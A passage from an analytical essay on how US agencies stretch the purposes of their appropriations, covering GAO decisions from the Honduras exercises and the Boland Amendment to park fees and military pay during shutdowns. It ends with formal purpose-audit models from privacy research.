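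GAO told the department to repay its operating accounts from the right appropriations, and to report a violation of the Antideficiency Act wherever it could not. As with the Energy Department's 2025 figures, GAO could not itself determine whether there was a violation, because that depended on how much money was left in other accounts.

Not all of the department's doubts were honest. Army lawyers had reviewed the plan in advance and viewed training much as GAO did. GAO also found that the command in charge had disregarded the department's earlier guidance on training. The command followed legal advice selectively. It had planned to build concrete tank traps but switched to earth after the lawyers warned that concrete would need construction or security assistance money.

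A stronger exclusion would have added little, because the words "not otherwise provided for" already excluded anything that Congress had funded elsewhere. The text lacked thresholds for how long a hut could last and still count as temporary, or how many weeks of instruction amounted to training. In a second decision, in January 1986, GAO confirmed that operating money could cover minor amounts of safety instruction, but "minor" is still a matter of degree.

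Congress was more specific about civilian aid later in 1986, when it authorised the armed forces to provide humanitarian and civic assistance alongside their military operations. It listed what this could include, such as medical care in rural areas, wells, basic roads and simple public buildings. A reviewer could then check whether a school was on the list instead of deciding whether building it was part of an exercise.

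### Splitting: a road and the $200,000 limit

The exception for minor construction also caused trouble. In a later exercise in Honduras, named after General Terencio Sierra, the US National Guard built roads, and Congress asked GAO whether the work had stayed within the $200,000 limit. GAO's *Honduras* (1987) compared the cost of materials and equipment with the limit, which did not apply to the exercise's total cost of about $10.7 million. The Defense Department had paid about $115,000 for materials and equipment, and the Honduran government about $190,000.

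Together these came to about $305,000, well over the limit. The department answered that the Guard had carried out two separate projects, each within the limit.

That may have been true. The law already defined a construction project as all the work necessary to produce a complete and usable facility or improvement. This definition works well for a barracks, because half a barracks is not usable. But a stretch of road can be complete and usable at almost any length, so planners can end one project and begin the next nearly anywhere. To judge whether the division was genuine, a reviewer would have to check when the planners made it. If they had drawn up one road and divided it only after adding up the costs, the second project would look like an excuse.

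The limit also counted only a small part of what the exercise cost. The $305,000 was about 3 per cent of the total, partly because the department's accounting rules left out the labour of its own troops. GAO's *Cost of Military Exercises in Honduras* (1986) had already found that the department's reported construction costs did not follow the rules on which expenses count, and that they omitted the cost of transporting the units and their equipment. Someone reading the statute would probably have imagined a much smaller job than it allowed.

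A better definition of "project" might have helped, but officials could still have divided a road into several projects. A limit on total spending for each exercise or year would have been harder to avoid, because dividing the work does not change the total. If Congress was worried about the scale of the work as well as the money, it also needed to count labour. Instead, by 1987 it had directed the department to charge future projects of this kind to construction appropriations, so officials could no longer use operating money by counting one road as two.

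### Denying that the rule covers the actor: the Boland Amendment

Officials can also accept what a prohibition means and deny that it applies to them. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Congress first tried to limit this support by its purpose, adopting an amendment by Representative Edward Boland in December 1982 that barred the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Defense Department from spending money "for the purpose of overthrowing the Government of Nicaragua". The administration continued to help the contras, arguing that its own aim was to stop weapons from reaching rebels in El Salvador. The contras wanted to overthrow the government, but Congress had not made clear whether their purpose counted or only the administration's.

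In October 1984 Congress adopted a stricter version, which covered spending that would have the effect of supporting military operations in Nicaragua, whatever its purpose. It applied to the CIA, the Defense Department and "any other agency or entity of the United States involved in intelligence activities". Staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and defence policy, then took over much of the work of supporting the contras. Oliver North, a Marine officer on that staff, helped the contras obtain money and weapons, partly with profits from secret arms sales to Iran.

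In September 1985 a lawyer for the president's Intelligence Oversight Board concluded that the amendment did not cover the council's staff. He had some basis for this, because Congress had named two agencies and only described the rest, and a 1981 executive order did not list the council as a member of the intelligence community.

But the same order made the council the highest body in the executive branch for guiding and directing intelligence work. The amendment also described the other agencies by their activities, so a staff that ran a secret supply operation arguably fit the description. The congressional committees that investigated the affair rejected the lawyer's argument in 1987, although a minority of members dissented.

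Congress could have closed this gap by forbidding any officer or employee of the United States to provide the help. That would have prevented the dispute about which bodies were "involved in intelligence activities". It would also have dealt with the problem that the amendment restricted only public funds, when much of the contras' money came from foreign governments and private donors.

But no wording could have helped a reviewer who did not know what the staff were doing. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, assured members of Congress in 1985 that his staff were obeying the law, and in 1988 he pleaded guilty to withholding information from Congress. Officials who trusted the legal argument would have had less reason to hide the operation, so hiding it looks more like bad faith than an honest reading of ambiguous wording. In 1991 Congress required the president to approve each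 covert action in writing and to name every government body with a significant part in it. That rule gives reviewers a document to check, and it works without deciding in advance which bodies do intelligence work.

### Using a nearby fund: park fees in the 2018–19 shutdown

The Antideficiency Act requires an agency to stop most of its work when its appropriation expires and Congress has not passed a new one. Agencies once read the act less strictly. According to the Congressional Research Service, no agency had generally closed for this reason before the Carter administration, and the Attorney General gave the first legal opinion on the subject in 1980. Since then, a lapse in funding has given officials a strong reason to look for money in accounts that have not expired.

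The National Park Service lost its operating appropriation on 22 December 2018. It left most parks accessible but stopped cleaning the toilets and collecting the rubbish, and sanitation problems soon developed. On 5 January 2019 the acting secretary of the interior told the service to pay for this work with visitors' fees until they ran out. The Federal Lands Recreation Enhancement Act of 2004 lets parks keep such fees and spend them without a new appropriation each year. By the time the lapse ended on 25 January, the service had committed $10,293,768 in fees.

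After Congress restored the operating appropriation, the department moved the charges to it and refilled the fee account. The acting secretary told members of Congress that this "simple, two-step approach" was a useful model for future lapses.

The operating appropriation and the 2004 act overlap. The appropriation covers the "management, operation, and maintenance" of the parks. The act allows fees to pay for "repair, maintenance, and facility enhancement" related directly to visitors' enjoyment, access, and health and safety. Cleaning a toilet could easily count as maintenance under either.

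GAO's *Department of the Interior* (2019) nevertheless held that the fees did not cover daily cleaning. The decision relied heavily on the department's own documents. For years the department had told Congress that fees paid for work such as rebuilding trails and repairing sewers. In its budget papers, it distinguished "maintenance" from "operations", listed cleaning toilets and emptying bins under operations, and charged them to the operating appropriation. The word "operation" appears in that appropriation, but the 2004 act uses it only for the costs of running the fee programme.

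GAO added that the department would have been wrong to use the fees even if they did cover cleaning, because the operating appropriation fitted the expense better. Even if the two funds had fitted equally well, the "pick and stick" rule would have required the department to keep using the operating appropriation, which it had already chosen for 2019. Since that appropriation had lapsed, the department had spent money it did not have and had violated the Antideficiency Act as well as the purpose statute.

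GAO reached this decision without the department's full defence. It had asked for a reply by 7 June 2019, but the department wrote back on 6 September, the day after GAO ruled. Paoletta (2020), the top lawyer at the White House budget office, later endorsed that letter and attached it to his own. The department made several arguments in it:

- The 2004 act also lets fees pay for "visitor service", and clean toilets are a service to visitors.
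- Parks had used fees for such work dozens of times since at least 2014. They had cleaned floating toilets at Lake Mead, for example, and disposed of rubbish at Cape Lookout.
- Congress meant the fees to supplement operating money, so the pick and stick rule should not apply. If it did, a park that once repaired a trail with fees might not know whether it could ever use operating money for that trail, or for any other.
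- In any case, the rule stops an agency from switching funds when it has used one up. Here Congress had let the appropriation expire, which the department considered a change in the law.

The first two arguments are fairly good. GAO's decision does not discuss the phrase "visitor service", and the earlier uses suggest that the department's practice was less consistent than its budget papers implied. Two competent reviewers reading only the text could have disagreed about whether fees could pay for cleaning.

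The department's conduct weakens its case. If the fees had been a proper source of money for the cleaning, the department would not have needed to move the charges afterwards. By moving them, it treated the fees as a loan to cover a period for which Congress had provided no operating money. The argument about expiry would also, oddly, give an agency more freedom when Congress provided no money than when it provided too little.

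The need was real, but the department had partly created it by leaving the parks open. It had closed them all during the 2013 shutdown.

GAO warned that it would treat any repetition as a knowing and wilful violation, for which officials can face a fine of up to $5,000 or two years in prison. The warning had little visible effect. Smith, a Park Service official, wrote that parks with fee money "never need to close their gates" during a lapse (National Parks Traveler, 2019). GAO told Congress in a letter the following April that the department had still not reported its violation (*Department of the Interior*, 2020). When funding lapsed again in October 2025, the department announced that it would use the fees again, according to *Potential violations of the Antideficiency Act* (2025), a letter to GAO from the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward.

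Better wording could probably have settled this case more easily than any other here. Congress could have added a sentence to the 2004 act saying whether fees may pay for daily operations when the operating appropriation has lapsed. Either answer would have removed the ambiguity the department relied on.

### Military pay from research money in 2025

The lapse that began on 1 October 2025 also covered military pay, which Congress funds one year at a time. Troops were next due to be paid on 15 October. The Defense Department planned to pay them with $8 billion of unspent research and development money from the previous year, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon preparing to pull $8 billion from ‘unobligated’ R&D coffers* (2025). Congress had made that money available for two years, so it had not expired.

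In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-8*, Trump (2025) ordered the department to pay the troops from any remaining funds whose purposes had a "reasonable, logical relationship" to military pay, consistent with the purpose statute. The phrase is close to the first step of the necessary-expense test, but the order did not mention the third step, which concerns competing appropriations.

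In Roll Call's *Trump's military pay move puts Congress in the back seat on spending* (2025), an administration official argued that research needs personnel, so their pay has a logical connection to research money. The official also said that Congress had always intended to keep the military fully funded, and that the president needed the troops to carry out his duties as commander in chief. According to the official, the payments did not violate the Antideficiency Act because the department clearly had money available.

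The department could not transfer the research money to the pay account, the way the administration had transferred defence money for the border wall in 2019. Kogan (2025), a budget expert at the left-leaning Center for American Progress who had advised the Biden White House budget office, explains why in *How Trump Violated the Law to Pay the Military*. An appropriation can be spent only for certain purposes and until a certain date. Transferred money takes on the limits of the account that receives it, and the appropriation for military pay had expired. According to Kogan, the administration therefore spent the research money directly on pay, a purpose that appropriation did not cover.

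Critics have the stronger argument. Some military personnel work on research, so their pay might pass the first step, but an infantry soldier's pay is much harder to connect to a research programme. The third step is a bigger obstacle, because Congress funds the troops' pay through separate, specific appropriations. As in the Navy's dredging case, the department can't justify using another fund by showing that the proper one is empty. In its Honduras decision, GAO treated a charge to the wrong fund as a violation of the Antideficiency Act if no proper fund could repay it. The official's point that the department had money available does not answer this, since the money has to be available for the purpose in question.

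The White House also cited earlier presidents who had spent money in similar ways. According to Kogan, most of the examples predate the Antideficiency Act, and Congress approved the spending afterwards in three of the four later ones. Congress would hardly have needed to do so if the presidents had already had the authority.

Unlike officials in the Boland affair, the administration acted openly, publishing its order and explaining its reasons. But it is hard to see this as honest doubt about what "research" means, because officials seem to have decided to pay the troops before they looked for a fund. Their reason for paying the troops was strong. Trump described missed pay as a serious threat to military readiness, and Roll Call found no Democrats who publicly opposed paying them, though some questioned the method.

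Officials had not always reached the same conclusion in urgent cases. *Armed Forces Compensation During a Lapse in Appropriations* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) reports that during the 2018–19 shutdown, in Trump's first term, the Coast Guard told its members that they would not be paid until Congress acted. Before the 2013 shutdown, Congress had passed the Pay Our Military Act, which automatically funded military pay during the lapse. A similar bill introduced in September 2025 never reached a vote, and the House had not met since 19 September, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2025).

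Stricter wording in the research appropriation would probably not have changed what happened. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026) explains that money left over from earlier acts was available for the purposes stated in those acts, and the purpose statute already contains the word "only". Congress could have added "and not for military pay", but a drafter cannot list every excluded use. The law lacked a permission of the kind Congress had supplied in 2013.

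The Defense Department concluded that the 2013 act did not cover funeral expenses or death gratuities, which go to the families of service members who die. Some members of Congress disagreed, and Congress passed a second act ten days later to provide for both. A later appropriation act lets the department charge death gratuities to unspent health money if the military pay accounts have no appropriation. A reviewer can apply that clause without asking whether health care has a logical relationship to a death gratuity.

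## Who reviews, on what record, and what a finding changes

An agency accused of stretching its mandate will usually reply that it was exercising its judgement. A reviewer has to allow some room for this, because a reviewer who accepted only the choices it would have made itself would in effect be running the agency. GAO therefore applies a looser standard, set out in a December 1988 decision. It asks whether an expense falls within the agency's "legitimate range of discretion", or whether the connection to an authorised purpose is "so attenuated as to take it beyond that range".

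This standard probably helps reviewers agree. Two people who disagree about the best way to stop a car bomb can still accept that searching cars is reasonable. But they may disagree about choices near the edge of what is reasonable, and both will approve some choices that the principal would have disliked.

An agency cannot extend the range by argument alone. It must interpret its statutes reasonably, and GAO held in 1938 that an official's justification "may not transcend the statutes". Congress can extend the range, and some government corporations have the legal power to decide which of their expenses are necessary. GAO accepts that these corporations have more discretion than an ordinary agency, although sound public policy still limits them.

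### Two agencies that GAO cleared

The Capitol Police checkpoints were a fairly easy case. In August 2004 the government raised the terror alert for the financial sectors of New York, northern New Jersey and Washington. The police also had intelligence suggesting that terrorists might attack the Capitol with vehicle bombs. From 2 August to 23 November they staffed the 14 checkpoints day and night and stopped every vehicle big enough to carry a large quantity of explosives. To cover the overtime, they took $9.6 million from the Emergency Response Fund, which Congress had created a week after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

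The chairman of a House subcommittee asked whether the chief of the Capitol Police had the authority to declare the emergency that the Emergency Response Fund seemed to require. GAO replied in *Capitol Police Use of Emergency Response Fund for Overtime Pay* (2005) that, despite its name, the fund did not depend on an emergency. Congress had listed five purposes for the fund, and the police checkpoints served two of them, countering terrorism and supporting national security. GAO held that law enforcement agencies are entitled to discretion in deciding how to protect national institutions, and it did not examine whether 14 checkpoints were too many or whether a threat to banks justified searching cars near Congress.

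GAO noted that congressional leaders had asked in October 2001 for money from the fund to cover police overtime. It did not discuss whether the force's ordinary salaries appropriation was the more specific source, although a similar question helped decide the park-fee case. The police had told GAO that that appropriation would not have been enough.

GAO's decision on two missile-defence radars was harder, because equipment bought for one was going to be used for the other. From 2018 to 2022, the statements accompanying the appropriation acts set aside money for a radar in Hawaii. Each year the Defense Department committed at least 98 per cent of it to components, software, environmental studies and the like. Congress then stopped setting money aside, and the department decided to store the radar panels as surplus. In January 2024 it began moving components to a facility that would modify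 them for a radar on Guam. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that this changed the purpose of the money and that the department should have notified Congress.

GAO's *Purpose Availability of Amounts Appropriated for Homeland Defense Radar-Hawaii* (2026) cleared the department because it had spent the Hawaii money on the Hawaii radar, and all of that spending was closely enough related to its purpose. The department then used Guam money to modify the leftover parts, and a 2021 statute had told it to "leverage existing programs of record" to speed up the Guam radar. GAO looked at what the department had paid for with each sum, whereas the committee was treating the purpose as something that stayed with the parts.

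That approach works only if the reviewer can trace the money. The last of the Hawaii money was available until September 2023, so the department could have quietly used some of it for Guam. The department told GAO that it had not, and GAO found no evidence that it had. Contracting records supported the department's account, since they showed no contracts specific to Guam until money for Guam was available.

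### What officials write down, and when

GAO's approval of the woodpecker guns depended on an administrative determination, a finding by the responsible officials that an expense serves the purpose of the appropriation. GAO held in 1981 that a reviewer has to work out what the statutes authorise and judge whether the agency's justification is adequate. A written determination gives the reviewer that justification.

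A written justification is more useful to reviewers if officials write it before they spend the money. At that point they don't know which objection they will face, so they have less opportunity to tailor their reasons to it. If they write it afterwards, they can look for whichever reason fits the rule.

In a mild example, the Capitol Police asked the appropriations subcommittees in February 2003 to let them use what remained of their emergency money for overtime in "emergency situations", but did not define an emergency. In January 2005, after they had spent the $9.6 million, officials told GAO that they had meant the police board to decide what counted. That may well be true, but nothing in the 2003 letter confirms it. The missing definition did no harm, because the fund was not limited to emergencies. If it had been, GAO would have had to decide how much to trust an explanation given almost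 two years after the request.

GAO accepts explanations written after the event, and it routinely asks agencies for their facts and legal views before it rules. But papers that officials wrote for some other reason are often better evidence. HUD's publicity for the Moscow exhibition and the Interior Department's old budget papers on park fees counted against those agencies, while the dates of the radar contracts helped the Defense Department.

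An official in doubt can ask GAO for an advance decision. By law, GAO must follow that decision when it later examines the account, so an official who follows it is protected even if GAO changes its position. The protection depends on the facts the official gave, such as the timetable of the 1993 conference breakfast.

Asking also takes time, and in the woodpecker case it took eight weeks. Reviews after the event can take much longer. GAO questioned the Defense Department about the radars in November 2024 and ruled in August 2026. Officials who expect GAO to refuse also have little reason to ask.

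### Two readings of the border-wall conditions

In 2019 GAO and a federal court disagreed about a few words in a statute. President Trump had asked Congress for $5.7 billion for barriers on the Mexican border. After a 35-day shutdown, Congress provided $1.375 billion, all for fencing in one sector, the Rio Grande Valley. On 25 February 2019 the Department of Homeland Security asked the Defense Department to build fences in four other sectors, under a law that lets the military help civilian agencies block drug-smuggling routes. The military's counter-drug account had less than a tenth of the money needed, so the Defense Department moved about $2.5 billion into it from other accounts, including Army pay.

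The department relied on section 8005 of its appropriation act for most of that money. The section let it transfer up to $4 billion between accounts, but only for higher priorities "based on unforeseen military requirements", and never for an item that had been "denied by the Congress". The same conditions applied to the rest.

GAO's *Availability of Appropriations for Border Fence Construction* (2019) found that the transfers met both conditions. GAO accepted the Defense Department's argument that a requirement was unforeseen if the department did not know about it when it submitted its budget and when Congress passed its appropriation. The president had campaigned for border fencing, but the military could build fences under the counter-drug law only if another department asked, and none had asked until February 2019. GAO took the meaning of "military requirement" from the department's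 own guidance, which covers any established need that justifies resources for an approved military task. GAO said it was "in no position to disagree" that the fences were a higher priority than the items that lost money.

GAO also concluded that Congress had not denied the item. The president's budget had not requested money for the military to build fences, so Congress had no such request to deny. Congress had given the border agency less than the president wanted, but GAO did not consider a smaller grant a denial. In 1963, for example, GAO had let NASA transfer another $4.4 million to an activity for which it had requested $10 million and received $8 million. Three congressional committees had objected to the border transfers, but a committee cannot make law by itself.

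In *State of California v. Donald Trump* (June 2020), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected both of these readings by two votes to one. The majority held that the requirement was the wall, not the letter requesting it, and Trump had been promising a wall since 2015. If only the date of the letter mattered, agencies could get round Congress by making their requests after it had settled the budget.

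The majority added that the Defense Department had expected this request anyway. In the previous fiscal year it had held back $947 million of its counter-drug money until the last quarter for possible use on border construction. The judges also did not think the requirement was military, since the fences were for a civilian department and neither project area in the case contained a military base. On the other condition, they held that Congress had refused to fund the wall and did not need to refuse again for every account the money might come from.

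GAO and the court cited the same page of a 1973 House report on the transfer power. GAO cited it to show that Congress wanted the department to have flexibility when conditions changed, while the court cited it to show that Congress wanted tighter control. Both readings are plausible, since Congress was granting a power and limiting it at the same time.

Much of the disagreement came from how broadly each side described the project. Everyone had foreseen "a border wall", and Congress had refused to pay for most of it. Neither was true of "fences that the military builds in four sectors at another department's request". Section 8005 does not specify which description of the item a reviewer should use. The lawyers who argued about Cliff Dam faced a similar choice between a single dam and a system of dams.

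The court seems to have had the better argument about "unforeseen". GAO's reading would let the executive branch make a need unforeseen by delaying a letter from one department to another. GAO's discussion of the word also omits the counter-drug money that the department had held back. The arguments about "denied" are more evenly balanced. Congress often grants less than an agency requests, and if every reduction were a denial, the department could seldom use its transfer power. The majority relied on how public and prolonged this refusal had been, but did not explain how clear a refusal has to be in an ordinary year.

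Under the range-of-discretion standard, GAO lets an agency choose among reasonable ways to serve a purpose. Here it also accepted the department's own definitions of the words that limited the department's power.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling did not stop the construction. In July 2019 the Supreme Court had let the work continue during a parallel case, because the government had made a sufficient showing that the environmental groups suing it had no right to bring their claim. The justices agreed in October 2020 to hear the dispute, but President Biden halted the project after taking office in January 2021. In July 2021 the justices vacated the judgment and sent the case back because of "the changed circumstances", according to the docket for the Supreme Court's *No. 20-138* (2021), so they never decided what the conditions meant.

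The transfers have since resumed in some form. GAO's *DOD Used Multiple Strategies to Fund Operations* (2026) reports that the department has transferred $608 million from or through its counter-drug account for border operations since the start of fiscal year 2025.

### Decidable, decided and enforced

The meaning of section 8005 was not very decidable, since competent reviewers read the same words differently, but GAO and the court each reached a decision. Whether anyone then acts on a decision may have little to do with how clear the text was. GAO reached a firm conclusion about the park fees, and the Interior Department later used the fees again. The Energy Department's ceiling for geothermal technologies was clear, but nobody has decided whether the department exceeded it.

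Sometimes an opinion is enough to end a dispute. Roll Call's *GAO Approves Police Use of Emergency Funds in 04* (2005) reports that after GAO cleared the Capitol Police, a spokesman for the House Appropriations Committee said GAO's opinion "closes the matter". That opinion required nobody to do anything, and such opinions are easier to accept.

If GAO finds that an agency has violated the Antideficiency Act, the agency is supposed to report the violation to the president and Congress and send GAO a copy. The report must give the relevant facts and explain what the agency has done about them. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2026) summarises nine such reports, most of them about violations that no outsider would have noticed. The National Science Foundation spent $38,666.73 on equipment for its director's office without notifying Congress. The Export-Import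 Bank approved a loan of almost $5 billion for a gas project in Mozambique before the White House budget office had released enough money to cover it.

Agencies write these reports themselves, and GAO does not audit them. The reports mostly describe new procedures and training. The Army National Guard overspent its bonus money by $102 million while its monitoring system was out of order, and its director "verbally counseled" the official responsible. As of 2006, GAO knew of no one who had ever been prosecuted for violating the act.

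Reporting a violation can also take years. During the 2018–19 shutdown, the Farm Service Agency recalled staff to its county offices without money to pay them. GAO found this illegal, and the Agriculture Department reported a violation of $53 million on 16 January 2025, almost six years after the shutdown ended.

GAO cannot force an agency to report a violation, repay an account or stop spending. The Justice Department does not accept that GAO's decisions bind the executive branch, because GAO is part of the legislative branch. The Supreme Court gave this view some support in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), which held that the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, could not exercise executive power because Congress can remove that official. When GAO and the Justice Department disagree, agencies generally follow the Justice Department.

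In 2019 the White House budget office also stopped instructing agencies to report violations that GAO had found but the agencies disputed. GAO responded that it would report such cases to Congress itself.

The government's lawyers do cite GAO when it helps them. In late 2020 they asked the Supreme Court to review a ruling against a separate set of border projects, which the Defense Department was funding with up to $3.6 billion of military construction money. The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* quoted GAO's 2019 opinion as evidence that Congress had long let the military build fences.

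### Who can go to court

A court can order an agency to stop only if someone can sue. That person must have suffered a concrete injury, which gives them "standing", and the law must also let them bring that kind of claim. Misspent money rarely injures anyone in particular, and federal taxpayers generally cannot sue over it, so it is hard to think who could have sued over the woodpecker guns.

The wall was unusual because it affected the land around it. California and New Mexico argued that the construction would harm endangered species and prevent them from enforcing their own environmental laws. The Ninth Circuit held that these alleged harms gave the states standing. It also let them enforce section 8005, even though Congress had written that section's limits mainly to protect its own power. The majority reasoned that if these states couldn't sue, no one could, and Congress surely had not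 intended that. Judge Collins dissented. He accepted that California had standing but thought no law allowed the states to bring the claim, and he would also have upheld the transfers.

Congress has trouble enforcing such limits itself. The House of Representatives sued over the same transfers, but a district judge dismissed the case in 2019 for lack of standing. An appeals court partly disagreed in 2020, but the Supreme Court vacated its ruling the following year. GAO can sue if the executive branch illegally withholds money, but it has no similar power when an agency spends money on the wrong thing.

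The Supreme Court's July 2019 order was therefore about who could sue, not whether the transfers were legal. Even if Congress had written section 8005 much more clearly, the government could still have won by arguing that the plaintiffs had no right to sue.

### GAO and the administration in 2025 and 2026

Some agencies still answer GAO's questions. The Defense Department replied to its letter about the radars in early 2025, within three months. The Energy Department and the White House budget office had not answered questions about the 2025 energy figures when GAO ruled. An agency with good records has an incentive to reply, but one that has overspent may do better by not replying, because GAO then has to write "to the extent that" instead of finding a violation.

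In 2025, Mark Paoletta of the White House budget office objected that GAO's inquiries were burdensome and intrusive. Russell Vought, who runs the office, accused GAO of partisanship. After GAO found that May that the Transportation Department had illegally withheld money for electric vehicle chargers, Vought dismissed its findings as inconsequential.

*Bowsher* supports the argument that an arm of Congress cannot give orders to the executive branch, but that argument does not explain why an agency should refuse to say how it spent its money. The charge of partisanship is hard to reconcile with the border-wall opinion, in which GAO approved one of Trump's most disputed policies. A federal court later rejected GAO's reasoning. The radar decision also went in the Defense Department's favour, although that spending took place under both Trump and Biden.

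Congress can weaken GAO too, because it sets the office's budget. In June 2025 the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would have cut GAO's funding from about $812 million to about $415 million. Congress kept the funding at roughly its existing level in the final act that November. The cut would have left GAO with fewer people to decide what each agency's appropriation covers, even though the wording of those appropriations would not have changed.

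## Formal definitions of acting for a purpose

GAO has never reduced its test to a formula, but computer scientists have tried to write one for privacy policies. If a hospital promises that its staff will use medical records only for treatment, software that checks access logs against that promise needs a definition of "for treatment" that does not rely on anyone's intuition. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) proposes that an action is for a purpose if the agent chose it as part of a plan to advance that purpose.

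Their main example is a physician who takes an X-ray and then sends the patient's record to a private practice he owns for a further test. He says he sent the record to reach a diagnosis, but an auditor suspects he wanted the fee.

Like GAO's test, the definition does not require strict necessity. If the physician must either consult a specialist or order a scan, neither step is necessary, but whichever he picks is for diagnosis. The step only has to be "non-redundant", meaning that the purpose would be less well served if he left it out and changed nothing else. The plan does not have to succeed either. A test that finds nothing can still have been for diagnosis, just as Bonneville's survey would have been in scope even if it had shown that rainmaking was hopeless.

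### The model behind the audit

Tschantz and colleagues represent planning as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choices whose results depend partly on chance. The model has a set of states (such as "the X-ray is unclear") and a set of actions. For each action in each state, it gives the probability of reaching each possible next state and a score for how well the action serves the purpose. A discount factor between 0 and 1, written γ, makes later scores count for less.

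The value of taking action *a* in state *s* is its immediate score plus the discounted value of what can follow:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ t(s, a, s′) × V(s′)

Here r is the score, t is the probability of moving from s to s′, and V(s′) is the highest total the agent can expect from s′ onwards. The sum runs over all possible next states. An agent planning only for this purpose always picks an action with the highest Q.

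In the physician's case, a diagnosis scores 12 and every other step scores 0. The X-ray has a 90 per cent chance of showing the problem clearly. If it is unclear, the private practice's test has an 80 per cent chance of making a diagnosis possible. Suppose γ is 0.9. When the X-ray is clear, diagnosing at once is worth 12, while sending the record first is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, because it delays the diagnosis and adds nothing. When the X-ray is unclear, sending the record is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64, and giving up is worth 0. A physician planning only for treatment would therefore send the record only if the X-ray is unclear.

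The audit has six steps:

1. Build the model, including the scores for the purpose in question.
2. Calculate the best total the agent could expect from each state.
3. Check that the logged behaviour is possible in the model.
4. Reject the log if any action in it was worth less than the best one available at the time.
5. Reject it if any action other than stopping was worth zero or less, since the agent could have stopped without losing anything.
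6. If the log passes every check, treat the result as inconclusive.

If the rule is that staff may use records *only for* treatment, rejection means a violation. If the rule is that they may *not* use them *for* profit, the auditor runs the same steps with scores for profit, and rejection clears the physician. An incomplete log makes both results harder to reach, because the auditor has to reject every sequence of actions that could have produced it. A log may also fail step 3 only because the auditor built the wrong model.

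### Why behaviour refutes a purpose more easily than it confirms one

Suppose the museum with the leaking roof may hire a roofer only for the purpose of keeping the building dry. Three firms bid: Ash, Birch and Cedar. The auditor scores them 10, 10 and 6 for that purpose, taking price and quality into account. The manager's brother owns Birch, so hiring it would also serve a forbidden purpose, enriching the manager's family. The scores for the forbidden purpose are 0, 5 and 0.

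If the manager hires Cedar, the choice fails the audit, because 6 is less than 10. If he hires Ash, the choice passes. The auditor can then repeat the audit with the scores for family gain. Ash's 0 is less than Birch's 5, so the auditor can conclude that the manager was not planning for family gain. If he hires Birch, the choice passes both audits. He may have wanted a dry building or to help his brother, and the auditor cannot tell which from the record. Tschantz and colleagues call this "tenable deniability".

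Even choosing Ash does not prove that the manager had the right purpose, since he may have had another motive that the auditor never thought to score. Tschantz and colleagues therefore consider it practically impossible to prove that someone obeyed an "only for" rule. They add that this matters less than it seems, because an agent who passes the audit is at least doing what an honest one would do.

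The physician has the same defence if the X-ray was unclear, since the referral was then the best step for treatment and also earned his practice a fee. The paper's version of this example contains a mistake. It scores each referral at 9 for profit and everything else at 0, and treats the whole log as consistent with profit. But the physician later makes a diagnosis, which earns nothing, so step 5 would reject the log and clear him. His deniability covers only the referral.

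Refutation has limits too. When the audit rejects Cedar, it shows only that the manager did not pick the best firm by the auditor's scores. He may have made an honest mistake about the bids, or known something the auditor did not. The audit would also have rejected Birch if the auditor had scored it 9.9 instead of 10, and few people could defend a difference of a tenth of a point. In an earlier report on the same idea, *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), Tschantz, Datta and Wing accept that the audit holds people to too high a standard. In *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, they later adopted a version of the model for agents who cannot fully observe the state they are in.

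Tschantz and colleagues write in the 2011 report that, because auditors often cannot detect an ulterior motive, organisations are justified in banning conflicts of interest and separating duties, even when this is inefficient. A hospital can forbid physicians to refer patients to their own practices, or require a second opinion before they do. The museum can refuse bids from relatives. A reviewer then has to find out who owns Birch, which is much easier than finding out why the manager chose it.

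### What people mean by "for a purpose"

Earlier methods for enforcing privacy policies seemed to assume that an action is for a purpose if it actually furthers that purpose. Tschantz and colleagues tested this idea against their own in an online survey. They received 207 completed questionnaires and kept 187, after excluding people who got two or more factual questions about the scenarios wrong.

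Every participant read four short stories about a hospital case worker who shared a patient's record with an outside specialist. The hospital's policy allowed this only for the purpose of treating the patient. In two stories, the case worker's sole goal was to treat the patient, and in the other two, it was to reduce the hospital's costs. In each pair, the specialist succeeded in treating the patient in one story and failed in the other.

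| Case worker's goal | Treatment succeeded? | Obeyed the policy | Did not obey | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Yes | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| Treatment | No | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| Lower costs | Yes | 24% | 71% | 5% |
| Lower costs | No | 17% | 79% | 5% |

Most participants judged the case worker by the plan rather than the result. When the goal was treatment, failure made almost no difference. But when the goal was to save money and the patient recovered anyway, about a quarter thought the case worker had obeyed the policy.

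The survey is good evidence of what the words mean to most people, but weaker evidence that reviewers could apply them, because the stories stated the case worker's goal and a real reviewer would have to infer it. Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that the stories also drew attention to plans, which may have favoured the planning account. Even though participants were told the goal, more than a quarter did not give the majority answer in the story where saving money led to a cure.

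### Agents with more than one purpose

The audit works best when the agent has one purpose at a time. The 2011 report describes a traveller from Philadelphia who has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture in Washington. For either trip, driving scores 2, flying scores 1 and staying at home scores 0. He has no time to drive to both, so he flies to both. His employer's auditor objects that he should have driven to New York, and the conference's auditor objects that he should have driven to Washington. Each is right about the purpose being audited, yet his plan seems sensible. Adding up the scores doesn't favour his plan over driving to one city and skipping the other, because both options total 2.

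Tschantz and colleagues could not resolve this case, but they had more success with purposes that an agent considers one after another. Suppose a company has promised not to contact children for marketing. It renames its website because the new name is easier to market, then tells its users, including children, to update their bookmarks. Tschantz and colleagues say the company has not broken its promise, because by the time it wrote to the children, it was planning only for customer service.

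This idea might explain GAO's ruling on the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's tax bill. Distributing the settlement was part of enforcing the law, but the commission would have paid the tax only to satisfy the Internal Revenue Service.

### The audit and GAO's test on the same referral

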